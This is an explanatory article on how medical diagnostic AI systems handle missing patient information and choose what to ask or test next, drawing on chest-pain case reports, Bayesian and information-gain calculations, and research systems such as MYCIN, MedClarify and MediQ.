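# Medical diagnostic AI with incomplete patient information

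## What can be missing when a system makes a diagnosis?

A medical diagnostic AI system is software that takes in facts about a patient and returns a likely disease, a ranked list of diseases, or the probability of one disease. The facts come from the patient's account, examinations, laboratory tests, scans, and records of earlier care. They are rarely all available at once, because patients leave symptoms out, blood tests take time, and an old heart tracing may be in another hospital's files. An information request, or counterquery, is a question to the patient, or a call for an examination, test or record, that a system makes before it diagnoses.

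Chest pain is a useful running example. It accounts for more than 6.5 million visits a year to American emergency departments, according to the *2021 Chest Pain Guideline* (Gulati, 2021), which is advice for doctors from American heart associations. Only about 5% of those patients have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one). The rest have anything from a strained muscle to a torn artery.

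### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

*Acute Coronary Syndrome and Acute Abdomen Suspected for Type B Aortic Dissection* (Ahmed, Hassan and Muthyala, 2024) describes a 77-year-old woman who came to hospital after six hours of chest and back pain. The pain had begun suddenly and grew worse when she breathed in. She had high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, and had previously had an operation for a perforated bowel. Her doctors measured her blood pressure in both arms, because an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, can make the two readings differ. Both were very high and almost equal. The differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain what the doctors knew so far, consisted of acute coronary syndrome, aortic dissection and a collapsed vertebra.

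Then the first results came in. A spinal X-ray ruled out the vertebra as the cause, and a chest X-ray showed no widening around the aorta. Her blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was slightly high. The electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, showed small new changes. The doctors narrowed the possible diagnoses to acute coronary syndrome.

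One raised troponin does not settle that question. Mills, Newby and colleagues, in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, require the level to rise or fall between samples before doctors call the injury acute, and they add that no single criterion can confirm a heart attack. Two hours later the woman's troponin had barely changed and a second ECG looked the same as the first. The cardiologists now thought her heart was an unlikely cause, so the doctors dropped the leading diagnosis, but they still did not reconsider the aorta. When her abdomen became more tender, they thought of her old bowel perforation and ordered an abdominal CT scan. At the upper edge of the scan, the radiologists saw an aortic dissection. By then she had been in hospital for 16 hours and in pain for almost 22. She recovered on medication.

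Aortic dissection was on the first list of possible diagnoses, but it was dropped without any test that could rule it out. According to *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a summary of the American guideline for family doctors, a chest X-ray of normal width cannot exclude it. Gulati reports a difference in pulse between the limbs in only about 30% of cases. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the abrupt onset and high blood pressure, both available within minutes of her arrival, pointed towards the aorta. For most of a day, no one noticed that the scan needed to check for dissection was missing.

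*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes to remedy this kind of lapse with BRACE, a support system that records which diagnoses a test has excluded and which the doctors merely set aside. In its worked example, a patient with chest pain returns after 38 hours. The record shows that a scan ruled out a clot in the lung but nobody ruled out inflammation of the sac around the heart, which proves to be the cause.

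*Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess* (Verdon, Junod and colleagues, 2010) measured how much each stage of a visit adds to diagnostic accuracy. Fifty-eight Swiss general practitioners recorded their diagnosis for 626 patients with chest pain before taking any history, and again after the history, after the examination and at the end of the visit. The researchers compared these with the diagnosis that stood a year later. The opening guess was right for 51% of patients. Accuracy was 11.7 percentage points higher after the history, 22.9 points higher after the examination and 30.9 points higher at the end of the visit, when it reached roughly 82%. The doctors could leave the opening guess blank, and did so for 185 patients. When they did guess, they were right for 319 of 441 patients, or 72%, so blank guesses account for much of the low starting figure.

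### Why the information is missing

A blank in a patient's file can have several causes, and the cause decides whether an information request will do any good.

| Cause of the gap | Example in chest pain | Can a request repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | Whether exercise brings the pain on | Yes, with a question |
| Not yet measured | A second troponin | Yes, at a cost in time, money or risk |
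| Not measurable here | A CT scan in a village clinic | Only by sending the patient elsewhere |
| Unknown to the patient | A past heart attack that no one explained to her | A question fails; a record or test may work |
| Withheld or misremembered | A medicine the patient prefers not to mention | Sometimes, though the answer may be false |
| Recorded elsewhere | An old ECG at another hospital | Yes, if the system can reach the record |

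The easiest missing facts to recover are those nobody has asked about, which patients often have no reason to volunteer. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, gives the example of a 42-year-old woman who has had a cough for six months. Weeks of X-rays, blood tests and trial treatments fail to explain it. When asked when the cough varies, she mentions exercise and cold air, which she had never connected with it, and the diagnosis is asthma.

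Timing, as well as cost, can limit which measurements are available. The second troponin sample should be taken one to three hours after the first, so it can't be available in the first ten minutes. Missing equipment is a harder limit. Mills and colleagues note that some health systems lack the imaging that doctors need to confirm a heart attack. Gulati says that a doctor's office without an ECG machine should send the patient to an emergency department.

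Patients' own accounts of their medical history are not always dependable. Eze-Nliam, Cain and colleagues (2012), in *Discrepancies between the medical record and the reports of patients*, compared questionnaire answers from 62 people in hospital with acute coronary syndrome against their medical records. Ten patients did not report a past heart attack that was in the record, and nine reported one that was not. It is unclear which source was right in each case, which is a problem for a system that has only one of them. *The reliability of medical illness reporting in a randomized clinical trial* cites a study in an inner-city emergency department where 71 of 114 patients (62%) gave a history of major illness that agreed with their records.

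Patients sometimes withhold information deliberately. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 81% of one online survey sample of American adults and 61% of another had at some time kept relevant information from a clinician, most often to avoid judgement or a lecture. These figures overstate the problem for diagnosis because they include anyone who had ever withheld information, and the most common secrets were disagreement with the clinician's advice and failure to understand it. Smaller shares, 15.5% of one sample and 10.4% of the other, had concealed a medicine. A participant in *Exploring Medical Information Needs and Accessibility in Swedish Dental Care*, an interview study, concluded that "just asking is not always enough" after meeting both forgetful and secretive patients.

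Records held elsewhere are easier to reach than they used to be. In 2025, 94% of American hospitals searched electronically for outside information and 79% merged what they received into their own records, according to *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026). But clinicians don't always use the records available to them. In ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), a US government brief, 71% of hospitals reported routine access to the outside information they needed, but only 42% reported that their clinicians routinely used it. Software might be better than a hurried doctor at reading these records, provided someone connects it to them.

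### Kinds of system and what they can do about a gap

Fixed-input models, the oldest and simplest systems in use, are statistical models that compute a risk from a set list of values and cannot obtain more information. For example, the HEART score for chest pain uses history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Guidelines Made Simple*. The calculation does not show whether an input is sound. Eze-Nliam and colleagues note that two of the three most common risk scores for acute coronary syndrome depend partly on what the patient reports.

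Symptom checkers, usually websites or phone apps, ask questions that their designers wrote in advance. The patient's answers determine which questions come next, so the system cannot take in a clue that the script did not anticipate. Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Chat systems built on them accept any description and can ask any question, but they can also answer the first message without asking anything. In an agent, the language model can also order an examination or a test, read the result and choose its next step.

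When information is missing, a system can fill it in, ask for it, diagnose without it, or defer the diagnosis. Doctors do much the same. In *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* (Burnett, Deelchand and colleagues, 2011), surgeons at three British teaching hospitals recorded what was missing at 1,161 appointments. Key information was missing for 175 patients (15%). The surgeons relied on the patient for help in 58% of those cases, decided without the information in 21%, and booked another visit for 20 patients. They judged that the missing information put about a fifth of the 175 patients at some risk of harm, mostly minor.

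Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, such as the average among similar patients. This allows a model that requires a fixed set of inputs to run, but the estimate comes from other patients' data. A language model can do something similar without an explicit step, by assuming that an unmentioned symptom is absent.

Asking for missing information is useful when someone can provide it. If the information does not exist or nobody can obtain it, the system must respond in another way. A separate theory covers how to choose which questions are worth asking and which tests are worth running.

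It is often right to make a diagnosis with incomplete information, since many missing facts would change nothing. The danger is a premature diagnosis, meaning a wrong one made while useful information was still available. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Diagnostic dilemmas in acute type A aortic dissection with acute myocardial infarction*, report the case of a 52-year-old man whose ECG and blood tests were consistent with a heart attack. Doctors gave him anti-clotting drugs and placed a stent in a coronary artery. Two days later, an ultrasound scan showed an aortic dissection, and the drugs made the bleeding harder to control during surgery. He died about three weeks after he fell ill. Zhou and Chen blame the failure to image the aorta early, although they acknowledge that the stent procedure may have caused the dissection.

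A system can defer, which means handing the case to a clinician, or abstain, which means only declining to give a diagnosis. An abstention without a referral is not much help to someone at home with chest pain.

### How researchers test whether a system asks well

For years, the standard test of medical language models was the exam question. The widely used MedQA set gives the model a case vignette (a short description of a patient) and several possible answers. In *Beyond MedQA*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) class such vignettes as "precise information", meaning that the text is dense with relevant facts and the answer can be reached with knowledge and simple reasoning. The question writer has already taken the history, chosen the tests and removed irrelevant details. With four options, random guessing also scores 25% on average.

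To test how well a system asks for missing information, researchers take a complete patient record, show the system only the opening complaint, and load the rest into a simulated patient, a program that reveals parts of the record only when asked. The system asks questions and orders tests, and the program answers from the record, until the system names a diagnosis, which the researchers compare with the one on file. Medical schools first used this method with actors. *Evaluation of the effect of a new clinical reasoning curriculum* describes an exam in which an actor playing a patient with palpitations disclosed her weight loss only to students who specifically asked about it.

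The hidden record can take several forms. *ASCODI*, a prototype by Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues that supports doctors investigating blackouts, stores each case as a tree of variables and values, so that "pain" branches into its location and duration. The doctor may open the entries in any order, and each entry has a certainty rating. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) starts from computer-generated patients and withholds about 49% of their recorded symptoms. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) has a second language model play the patient, with optional habits such as answering curtly, insisting on a self-diagnosis, or disclosing an important fact late. These habits are separate from the medical facts, so they don't change the correct diagnosis.

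Xiao and colleagues report that diagnostic systems score lower when they have to ask for facts, and asking questions does not by itself restore their scores. *MedClarify* (2026) removed parts of published cases and compared a model that answered immediately with one that asked follow-up questions without an explicit rule for choosing them. The questions helped only a little, but a version that used a mathematical criterion to choose them did better.

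In simulated patients, the missing information is mostly the kind a system can get by asking a question or ordering a test. The record is complete, the program can find anything in it, and scan results come back as soon as the system orders them. Unless the designers add forgetfulness, lies or a broken scanner, a good score shows that the system can handle facts nobody has asked for or measured yet, but it is little evidence of how well the system handles the other causes of missing information in the table.

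### What reliability means here

Below, reliability covers accuracy, calibration, consistency and safe behaviour when information is lacking. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. This measure can be lenient. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, for example, counts a case as correct if the right disease appears anywhere among five suggestions.

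A calibrated system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About seven in ten of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence should be correct, and its confidence should normally drop if someone deletes the troponin result. A consistent system reaches the same diagnosis from the same facts when the patient rambles or mentions them in a different order, and when the tester reruns the case.

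A safe system keeps a dangerous disease on its list of possible diagnoses until sufficient evidence rules it out. It requests that evidence and hands the patient over if it cannot get it. Accuracy and calibration do not guarantee this behaviour. Two hours into the 77-year-old woman's stay, a system might reasonably have ranked acute coronary syndrome first, with modest confidence, but it would still have been unsafe if it let her wait until evening for a scan of her aorta.

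## How can a system work out what to ask or test next?

Two hours into the 77-year-old woman's stay, her doctors could have repeated her ECG, asked again how the pain began, or scanned her aorta. To choose between such options, a system has to estimate how far the possible findings from each would shift the probabilities of the diseases on its list, and how much that shift would matter to the patient.

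Researchers worked out the mathematics of choosing the next question or test long before language models existed. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) used logic, probability and value theory to explain how doctors reason. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, Gorry and Barnett (1968) described a program that weighed the risk of diagnosing immediately against the cost of further tests and the value of the evidence they might provide. The program rescored the remaining tests as information about the patient came in. They applied the idea to congenital heart disease in *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (1968).

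### From a result to a probability

The calculation starts from the pretest probability, which is how likely a condition is before a given result comes in. Bayes' rule combines that probability with the result. It needs the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative). From these comes the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a result occurs in people with the disease and in people without it:

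- likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity
- odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical patient has a 20% chance of a serious disease, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). Test A is cheap and has a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of only 50%. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9, which raises the odds to 0.475, a probability of 32%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the probability to 2.4%.

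A question works the same way. People with a torn aorta answer yes to "Did the pain start suddenly?" more often than people with a strained muscle do. With several diseases on the list, the system multiplies the probability of each by how often people with that disease give the patient's answer, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

### Measuring the gain in information

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For each possible diagnosis one multiplies its probability *p* by the base-2 logarithm of *p*, then adds up the products and reverses the sign:

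H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely diagnoses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain diagnosis gives 0. The hypothetical patient, who has a 20% chance of having the disease, starts with 0.72 bits.

Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy that an answer would bring. The system calculates the entropy after each possible answer, weights it by how likely that answer is, and subtracts the weighted average from the current entropy. Test A comes back positive in 59% of such patients and leaves 0.91 bits of entropy, which is more than before because the probability of disease rises from 20% to 32%, closer to even odds. It comes back negative in the other 41% and leaves 0.17 bits. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is 0.12 bits. Test B is more expensive, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

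| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if positive | 1.9 | 18 |
| Likelihood ratio if negative | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Probability after a positive result | 32% | 82% |
| Probability after a negative result | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Share of patients who test positive | 59% | 22% |
| Expected information gain | 0.12 bits | 0.44 bits |

Test B scores much higher on this measure, but only because of its positive results. The two tests are almost equally good at ruling the disease out. Information gain also doesn't account for what a test costs or what anyone would do with the result.

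### What the answer would change

A test is useful only if its result could alter what happens to the patient. Suppose treatment brings a certain benefit to someone who has the disease and does a certain harm to someone who does not. Treating is the better bet when the probability of disease times the benefit exceeds the probability of no disease times the harm. Rearranging gives the treatment threshold:

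treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. The threshold also depends on the patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that it is lower for someone severely ill, because withholding treatment harms that patient more.

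Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added two thresholds for doctors who have a test available. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Only between the two is the test worth doing. In these formulas "burden" means the test's own cost and risk, measured in the same units as harm and benefit:

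- testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × harm + burden) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit)
- test-treatment threshold = (specificity × harm − burden) ÷ (specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit)

If treatment has a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9 for the invented patient, and test B has a burden of 0.2, the treatment threshold is 10% and test B is worth doing when the probability of disease is between about 3% and 41%. A heavier burden narrows that range from both ends.

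Clinical guidelines contain such limits, though they don't always include the reasoning. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) examines the European Society of Cardiology's 2013 advice on stable coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries. The society advised against testing below a pretest probability of 15% and recommended diagnosing without tests above 85%, on the grounds that non-invasive tests are right about 85% of the time. The formulas give exactly those limits if the test has no burden and needless treatment is as bad as missed disease, but both assumptions are hard to defend for a heart condition.

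The threshold model has influenced practice less than its simplicity might lead one to expect. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those doctors act on. They also find that it doesn't apply to some problems. For instance, a recurrent blood clot is both the disease the doctor is predicting and the harm that treatment should prevent, so the model counts the same event twice. Their revised version lets a patient who especially fears side effects set a higher threshold for treatment.

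A test's value of information is the expected benefit of the best decision made with its result, minus the expected benefit of the best decision made without it. Subtracting the test's burden gives its net value. If every possible result would lead to the same treatment, the value of information is zero, even if the test greatly reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis.

### When the weaker test should go first

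Test B stops being worthwhile when the probability of disease is below about 3%. A negative result on cheap test A lowers that probability to 2.4%, so the workup ends there. Doing A first therefore spares 41% of patients test B. The table compares this plan with giving everyone test B. Its figures are for 1,000 invented patients, 200 of whom have the disease, and assume that the two tests make their errors independently.

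| Per 1,000 patients | Test B for all | Test A, then B if A is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of B tests | 1,000 | 590 |
| Healthy patients spared treatment | 760 | 780 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 29 |
| Net value before paying for test A | 380 | 401 |

These patients have a 20% chance of being ill, which is above the treatment threshold, so without a test the doctor would treat them all. The net value adds 1 for every healthy patient spared treatment and subtracts 9 for every ill patient missed and 0.2 for every test B. Before counting the A tests, starting with A is better by 21 units. To keep an advantage, 1,000 A tests must subtract less than that in total, so the deduction for each A test can be at most about a tenth of that for a B test. Starting with A requires fewer B tests, but it misses nine more ill patients, which cancels most of that saving. Patients who test positive on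 A and negative on B have a 4.8% chance of being ill, low enough to go untreated but perhaps high enough to justify a third test.

The most informative test need not be the best one to start with, though the difference can be small. Böttcher and Felder find the same with published test data. When treatment requires both tests to be positive, or when either positive is enough, the order doesn't affect the final accuracy, only how often the second test is needed. For prostate cancer, they consider two equally burdensome blood tests that must both be positive. They put the test with 78% specificity before the one with 40%, because fewer patients then need a second test.

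Their coronary example, which is closer to chest pain, compares two tests. A treadmill exercise test has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 77%, and costs $100. A CT scan of the heart's arteries has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%, and costs $394. When the benefit of treatment is more than a hundred times the harm, the best plan can be to start with the treadmill test, scan only the patients who test negative, and send those who test positive straight to treatment. This is sensible only because the calculation gives so little weight to the harm of needless treatment.

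### Taking the estimates from a language model

These methods all require knowing how often each disease produces each answer. In an open conversation, the system can ask almost anything, and no published table gives these frequencies. Some recent systems get them from a language model instead.

*MedClarify*, published in February 2026, is a full attempt at working out what a diagnostic system should ask or test next. Its developers first measured how much missing facts reduce accuracy. They took 469 published cases from three collections and sorted the facts in each into six categories. Llama 3.3-70B, a downloadable language model from Meta, diagnosed every case from the complete file and again with one category hidden. Hiding laboratory findings lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, imaging by 16.6, symptoms by 7.2 and the physical examination by 7.1. Hiding past illnesses or social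 history lowered it less. Published cases often depend on a decisive test, so symptoms may matter more in everyday practice.

To choose a question, the system has the language model list five possible diagnoses and give each a confidence score. The model then writes four questions, each meant to draw out evidence against the leading diagnosis and in favour of one of the others, and a fifth to look for diseases not yet on the list. The system prompts the model twice for each question, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no, and collects the two revised lists.

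The average fall in entropy makes up half of a question's score. Another 35% rewards questions whose two answers point to very different kinds of disease, as grouped by the chapters of the International Classification of Diseases. The last 15% rewards questions that keep a broad range of diagnoses open. After the simulated patient answers the highest-scoring question, the system applies Bayes' rule, so that earlier answers keep their influence, and repeats the process. It asks at most ten questions.

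In one case, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A version of the system that didn't score its questions asked ten, mostly about the heart, lungs and aorta, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. The version that scored them also asked about vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

In the hardest test, the developers hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main symptom. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the system's first-choice diagnosis was correct. The NEJM cases come from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

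| | NEJM | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate diagnosis, almost everything hidden | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| After unscored questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
| After scored questions | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Immediate diagnosis, complete case | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |

Averaged over the three collections, scored questions beat an immediate ("single-shot") diagnosis by 26.9 points. The share of wrong diagnoses fell by roughly a third, from about 83% to 57%. (The paper's introduction puts the relative cut at 48%, which does not match its own results.) However, an immediate guess from age, sex and one symptom is a weak baseline. Unscored questions gained about 21 of the 27 points, and scoring the questions added 5.7.

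Scoring questions helped more when a single important category of information was missing. On the NEJM cases with imaging hidden, scoring added 22.8 points over asking unscored questions. But the advantage may shrink as models improve. On the MediQ cases, scoring added only 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three models when asking unscored questions.

The experiment put no price on questions or tests, so the scores show little about choosing between a question and an expensive scan. The developers also acknowledge that real patients give vaguer and more contradictory answers than the system received. The table shows that Llama was right in fewer than half of the cases even with the complete file. Scored questions brought it within about two points of that accuracy, so most of its remaining errors had some cause other than missing facts.

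Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, take more care over the probabilities, but they tested their method on guessing games and film preferences, not medical cases. In 20 Questions, a language model proposes possible answers, such as animals. The method discards any that conflict with the replies so far and treats the rest as equally likely. It then has the model predict the answer to each possible question for each remaining candidate, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. Across six models and three kinds of target, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask good questions.

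Choudhury and colleagues also subtract from a question's score any uncertainty about the reply that would remain if the correct diagnosis were known. This lowers the score of questions whose replies are hard to predict but don't help distinguish between diseases. For example, asking a patient with chest pain whether she slept well last week might not help, because the reply may be hard to predict but about equally likely to be yes with one disease as with another.

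### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formulas depend on the accuracy of the probabilities that go into them. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models often proposed candidates that earlier replies had already excluded, and became too sure too early, more so as the game went on. When the researchers removed the step that discards excluded candidates, leaving the formula to use the model's raw beliefs, GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it achieved with no formula.

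*MedClarify* argues that its confidence scores need only put the diagnoses in a meaningful order, but entropy depends on the actual numbers. Two diagnoses at 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.47 bits, while the same two at 55% and 45% have 0.99 bits. A system that ranks the diagnoses correctly but gets the numbers wrong can therefore pick the wrong question. Calibration did improve, with a typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 16 percentage points, compared with 37 for unscored questions, but 16 points is still a wide gap for scores used to choose questions.

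*MedClarify* also simplifies the scoring by giving the answers yes and no a weight of one half each, however unlikely one of them is. Suppose a sign appears in 5% of people with a disease and 0.1% of people without it. For the patient with a 20% chance of the disease, asking about the sign has a true expected gain of 0.02 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Equal weights raise that to 0.18 bits, close to test A's 0.19 under the same weighting. The system may therefore waste turns asking about signs that would be strong evidence but that hardly anyone has.

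A system can use a language model's judgements without treating them as true probabilities. Marozzo and Liò (2026) do this to diagnose faulty machines in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*. Their system gives each possible cause a rough plausibility weight, limits how much one answer can change that weight, and always keeps an "other cause" on the list. It asks about observations that would distinguish between two rival explanations, such as whether a pump's motor hums when it fails to start. However, this method can't measure how useful a question is, which a system needs to do to compare a question with a scan.

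Another weakness is that findings often overlap. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if, among people with the disease and among people without it, one result doesn't help predict the next. Suppose the patient at 20% tests positive on test B, and a second test picks up the same harmless abnormality whenever the first one did. The second result adds nothing, so the probability should stay at 82%, but a system that multiplies by 18 again arrives at 99%. Symptoms also overlap. A patient who is sweating is more likely to feel sick as well, whatever the cause. Böttcher and Felder accept that real results may be correlated, but they assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy separately.

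*MedClarify* and the method of Choudhury and colleagues both choose each request by considering only the next answer, so they undervalue a request whose main use is to make the following one informative. A first troponin sample is useful partly because doctors can compare the second with it, but scoring each sample alone ignores this benefit. Scoring tests individually by value of information has the same problem. If neither of two tests could move the patient across the treatment threshold alone, each scores zero, even when the two together could. Böttcher and Felder avoid the problem by comparing whole sequences of tests. Three tests already produce 33 plans, counting each order and each rule for combining results, so the approach does not extend easily to a system that can ask anything.

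The most important weakness of information gain for safety is that it can neglect rare, dangerous diseases. For example, a patient with chest pain might have a 1% chance of aortic dissection and otherwise nearly even odds of a strained muscle or acid reflux. A question that perfectly separated muscle strain from reflux would gain about 1 bit, while a perfect scan for dissection would gain only 0.08 bits because the result is so likely to be negative. A system that follows information gain alone would ask about reflux first and may never test for dissection.

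Taking the consequences of misdiagnosis into account reverses the order. If missing a dissection is 500 times as bad as confusing a strained muscle with reflux, settling the minor question prevents an expected loss of about 0.5, since a guess would be wrong half the time. Ruling dissection in or out prevents an expected loss of 5 (a 0.01 probability × 500), so the scan can be ten times as burdensome as settling the minor question and still be equally worthwhile. The extra terms in *MedClarify*'s score favour a wider search, which may add dissection to the list of possible diagnoses, but the score doesn't account for how dangerous a disease is. Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program accounted for the consequences of possible misdiagnoses.

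## How are systems built and trained to ask?

Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program needed someone to supply the probability of each finding in each disease before it could score a test. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, which instead used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Each rule included a specialist's estimate of how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

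### Rules and scripts

MYCIN worked backwards from a conclusion to the facts that would support it, a method known as backward chaining. To test whether the bacterium *Bacteroides* had caused a blood infection, it collected every rule that ended in that conclusion. One of them required that the bacteria had probably entered the body through the gut. MYCIN first looked for other rules that could settle the point of entry and worked back through their conditions. It asked the doctor when no rule could supply the fact. For laboratory results, it asked the doctor before trying any rules. Each question therefore gathered a fact that a particular rule needed, and a doctor could type "why" to see which rule it was.

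The doctor could also answer "unknown". If the missing fact was a laboratory result, MYCIN tried to infer it from other rules. If that failed, it dropped the rule that needed the fact and moved on to the rest, so it could still reach a conclusion, though often with less support.

Scripted symptom checkers ask patients questions. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes one that the telemedicine company Dialogue has deployed. Its knowledge base, drawn from more than 20,000 medical papers, covers 440 diseases and 802 symptoms and items of medical history. The patient enters their age, their sex and an initial symptom. The system picks a matching group of complaints, such as coughs, sore throats and breathing trouble, asks its questions, and returns a ranked list of diseases.

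*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information such a script collects. The study tested Ubie, a commercial Japanese symptom checker with fixed multiple-choice questions, on 66 cases that volunteers acted out. Doctors then checked the transcripts against a list of the relevant facts in each case. Ubie collected 95% of the past medical history but only 4% of the family history. It covered 51% of the list overall, but its designers did not build it to complete this list, so the figure is a poor guide to how well it diagnoses.

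### Learning from invented patients

With reinforcement learning, a program learns what to ask by trial and error, so nobody has to script the order of its questions. It questions thousands of recorded or invented patients, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. Someone still has to decide what earns the reward.

DDXPlus contains about 1.3 million invented patients for this kind of training and covers 49 diseases. For each patient, a generator draws an age and sex from census data, then a disease, then symptoms and medical history according to how often they accompany that disease. Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave each patient's age, sex, symptoms and history all at once to Dialogue's symptom checker and stored the differential diagnosis it returned.

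They then trained a reinforcement learning system called AARLC in two ways. The first version learned to name the patient's actual disease. It was right 99% of the time after fewer than seven questions on average, but uncovered only 33% of the patient's symptoms and history. The second version learned to reproduce the whole differential. It asked more questions and uncovered 55%, and its list of diseases matched the stored one far better (a score of 78 out of 100, up from 31).

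Naming the correct disease is too narrow a goal for a system, as one of the invented patients shows. She is 79, her chest pain gets worse with exertion, and she has a collapsed lung. Angina and heart attack together make up 62% of her differential, and the collapsed lung only 6%. A doctor who reviewed the case pointed out that a system scored only on the true disease would leave out key questions about her heart. She would answer no to them, so they would do little to identify the collapsed lung, but a doctor needs those answers before ruling out heart disease.

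*Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) trains its system, CASANDE, with a reward that is higher when the system explores widely before trying to confirm a diagnosis and when it prioritizes severe diseases.

An accuracy of 99% also reflects how simple the simulated patients are. The generator draws most symptoms independently once it has chosen the disease, and it raises the rates of very rare diseases to a minimum of 10% so they appear often enough. A system trained on these patients learns the wrong pretest probabilities. Researchers still use the data. *CLIMB* (2026), for example, combines DDXPlus records to create patients with several diseases at once.

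Training on real records avoids some of these problems. Zou, He and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Diagnostic Assistance in Medical Inquiry*, trained a system called MedRIA on about 900,000 emergency and paediatric consultations from hospitals in Shenzhen, China. MedRIA moves from symptoms and history to physical examination, then to laboratory tests and scans, and cannot return to an earlier stage. Training rewards it for asking about something the original doctor also recorded, and rewards it more if the finding shifts the predicted diagnosis. It loses reward if it moves to the next stage before asking all the questions the doctor asked.

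In a simulated collaboration with emergency doctors, MedRIA cut the average number of inquiries from 13.3 to 6.0 and still separated the possible diagnoses well. But most of the patients had ordinary infections of the nose and throat. The reward also favours imitating the original doctor, because a useful question that the doctor never asked has no answer in the record and gets no reward.

### MediQ and the problem with telling a model to ask

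*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that simply telling language models to ask questions made them perform worse, even though they can ask about anything.

In their test, an "expert" program sees a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can question a simulated patient. This patient is a language model that holds the rest of an exam vignette, split into single facts, and replies by selecting the facts that answer the question. When it selected facts, 89% of its statements agreed with the record, compared with 56% when it replied freely. The full version of the expert works in five steps:

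1. It writes an initial assessment of the symptoms, the answer options and what is missing.
2. It rates its confidence. If this is too low, it abstains from answering and goes on to step 3. Otherwise it skips to step 5.
3. It asks the patient for one fact.
4. It adds the question and the reply to its notes and returns to step 2.
5. It chooses an answer.

Li and colleagues compared this loop with a basic expert, which they told only to ask a question or give an answer at each turn. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the MedQA cases.

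| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No facts about the patient | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and complaint, answering at once | 45.6% |
| Same start, with an instruction to ask or answer | 42.2% |
| Same start, with the best confidence step | 50.2% |
| The complete vignette | 55.8% |

Simply instructing models to ask questions lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3% across the models tested, compared with answering immediately. In most cases the models asked no questions. When they did, they often repeated themselves or asked for information that the record did not contain.

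GPT-3.5 did obtain helpful facts by asking questions, but it had trouble using them when they were scattered through a dialogue. When Li and colleagues deleted the repeated questions from its finished conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, its accuracy rose to 2.3 points above that of an immediate answer.

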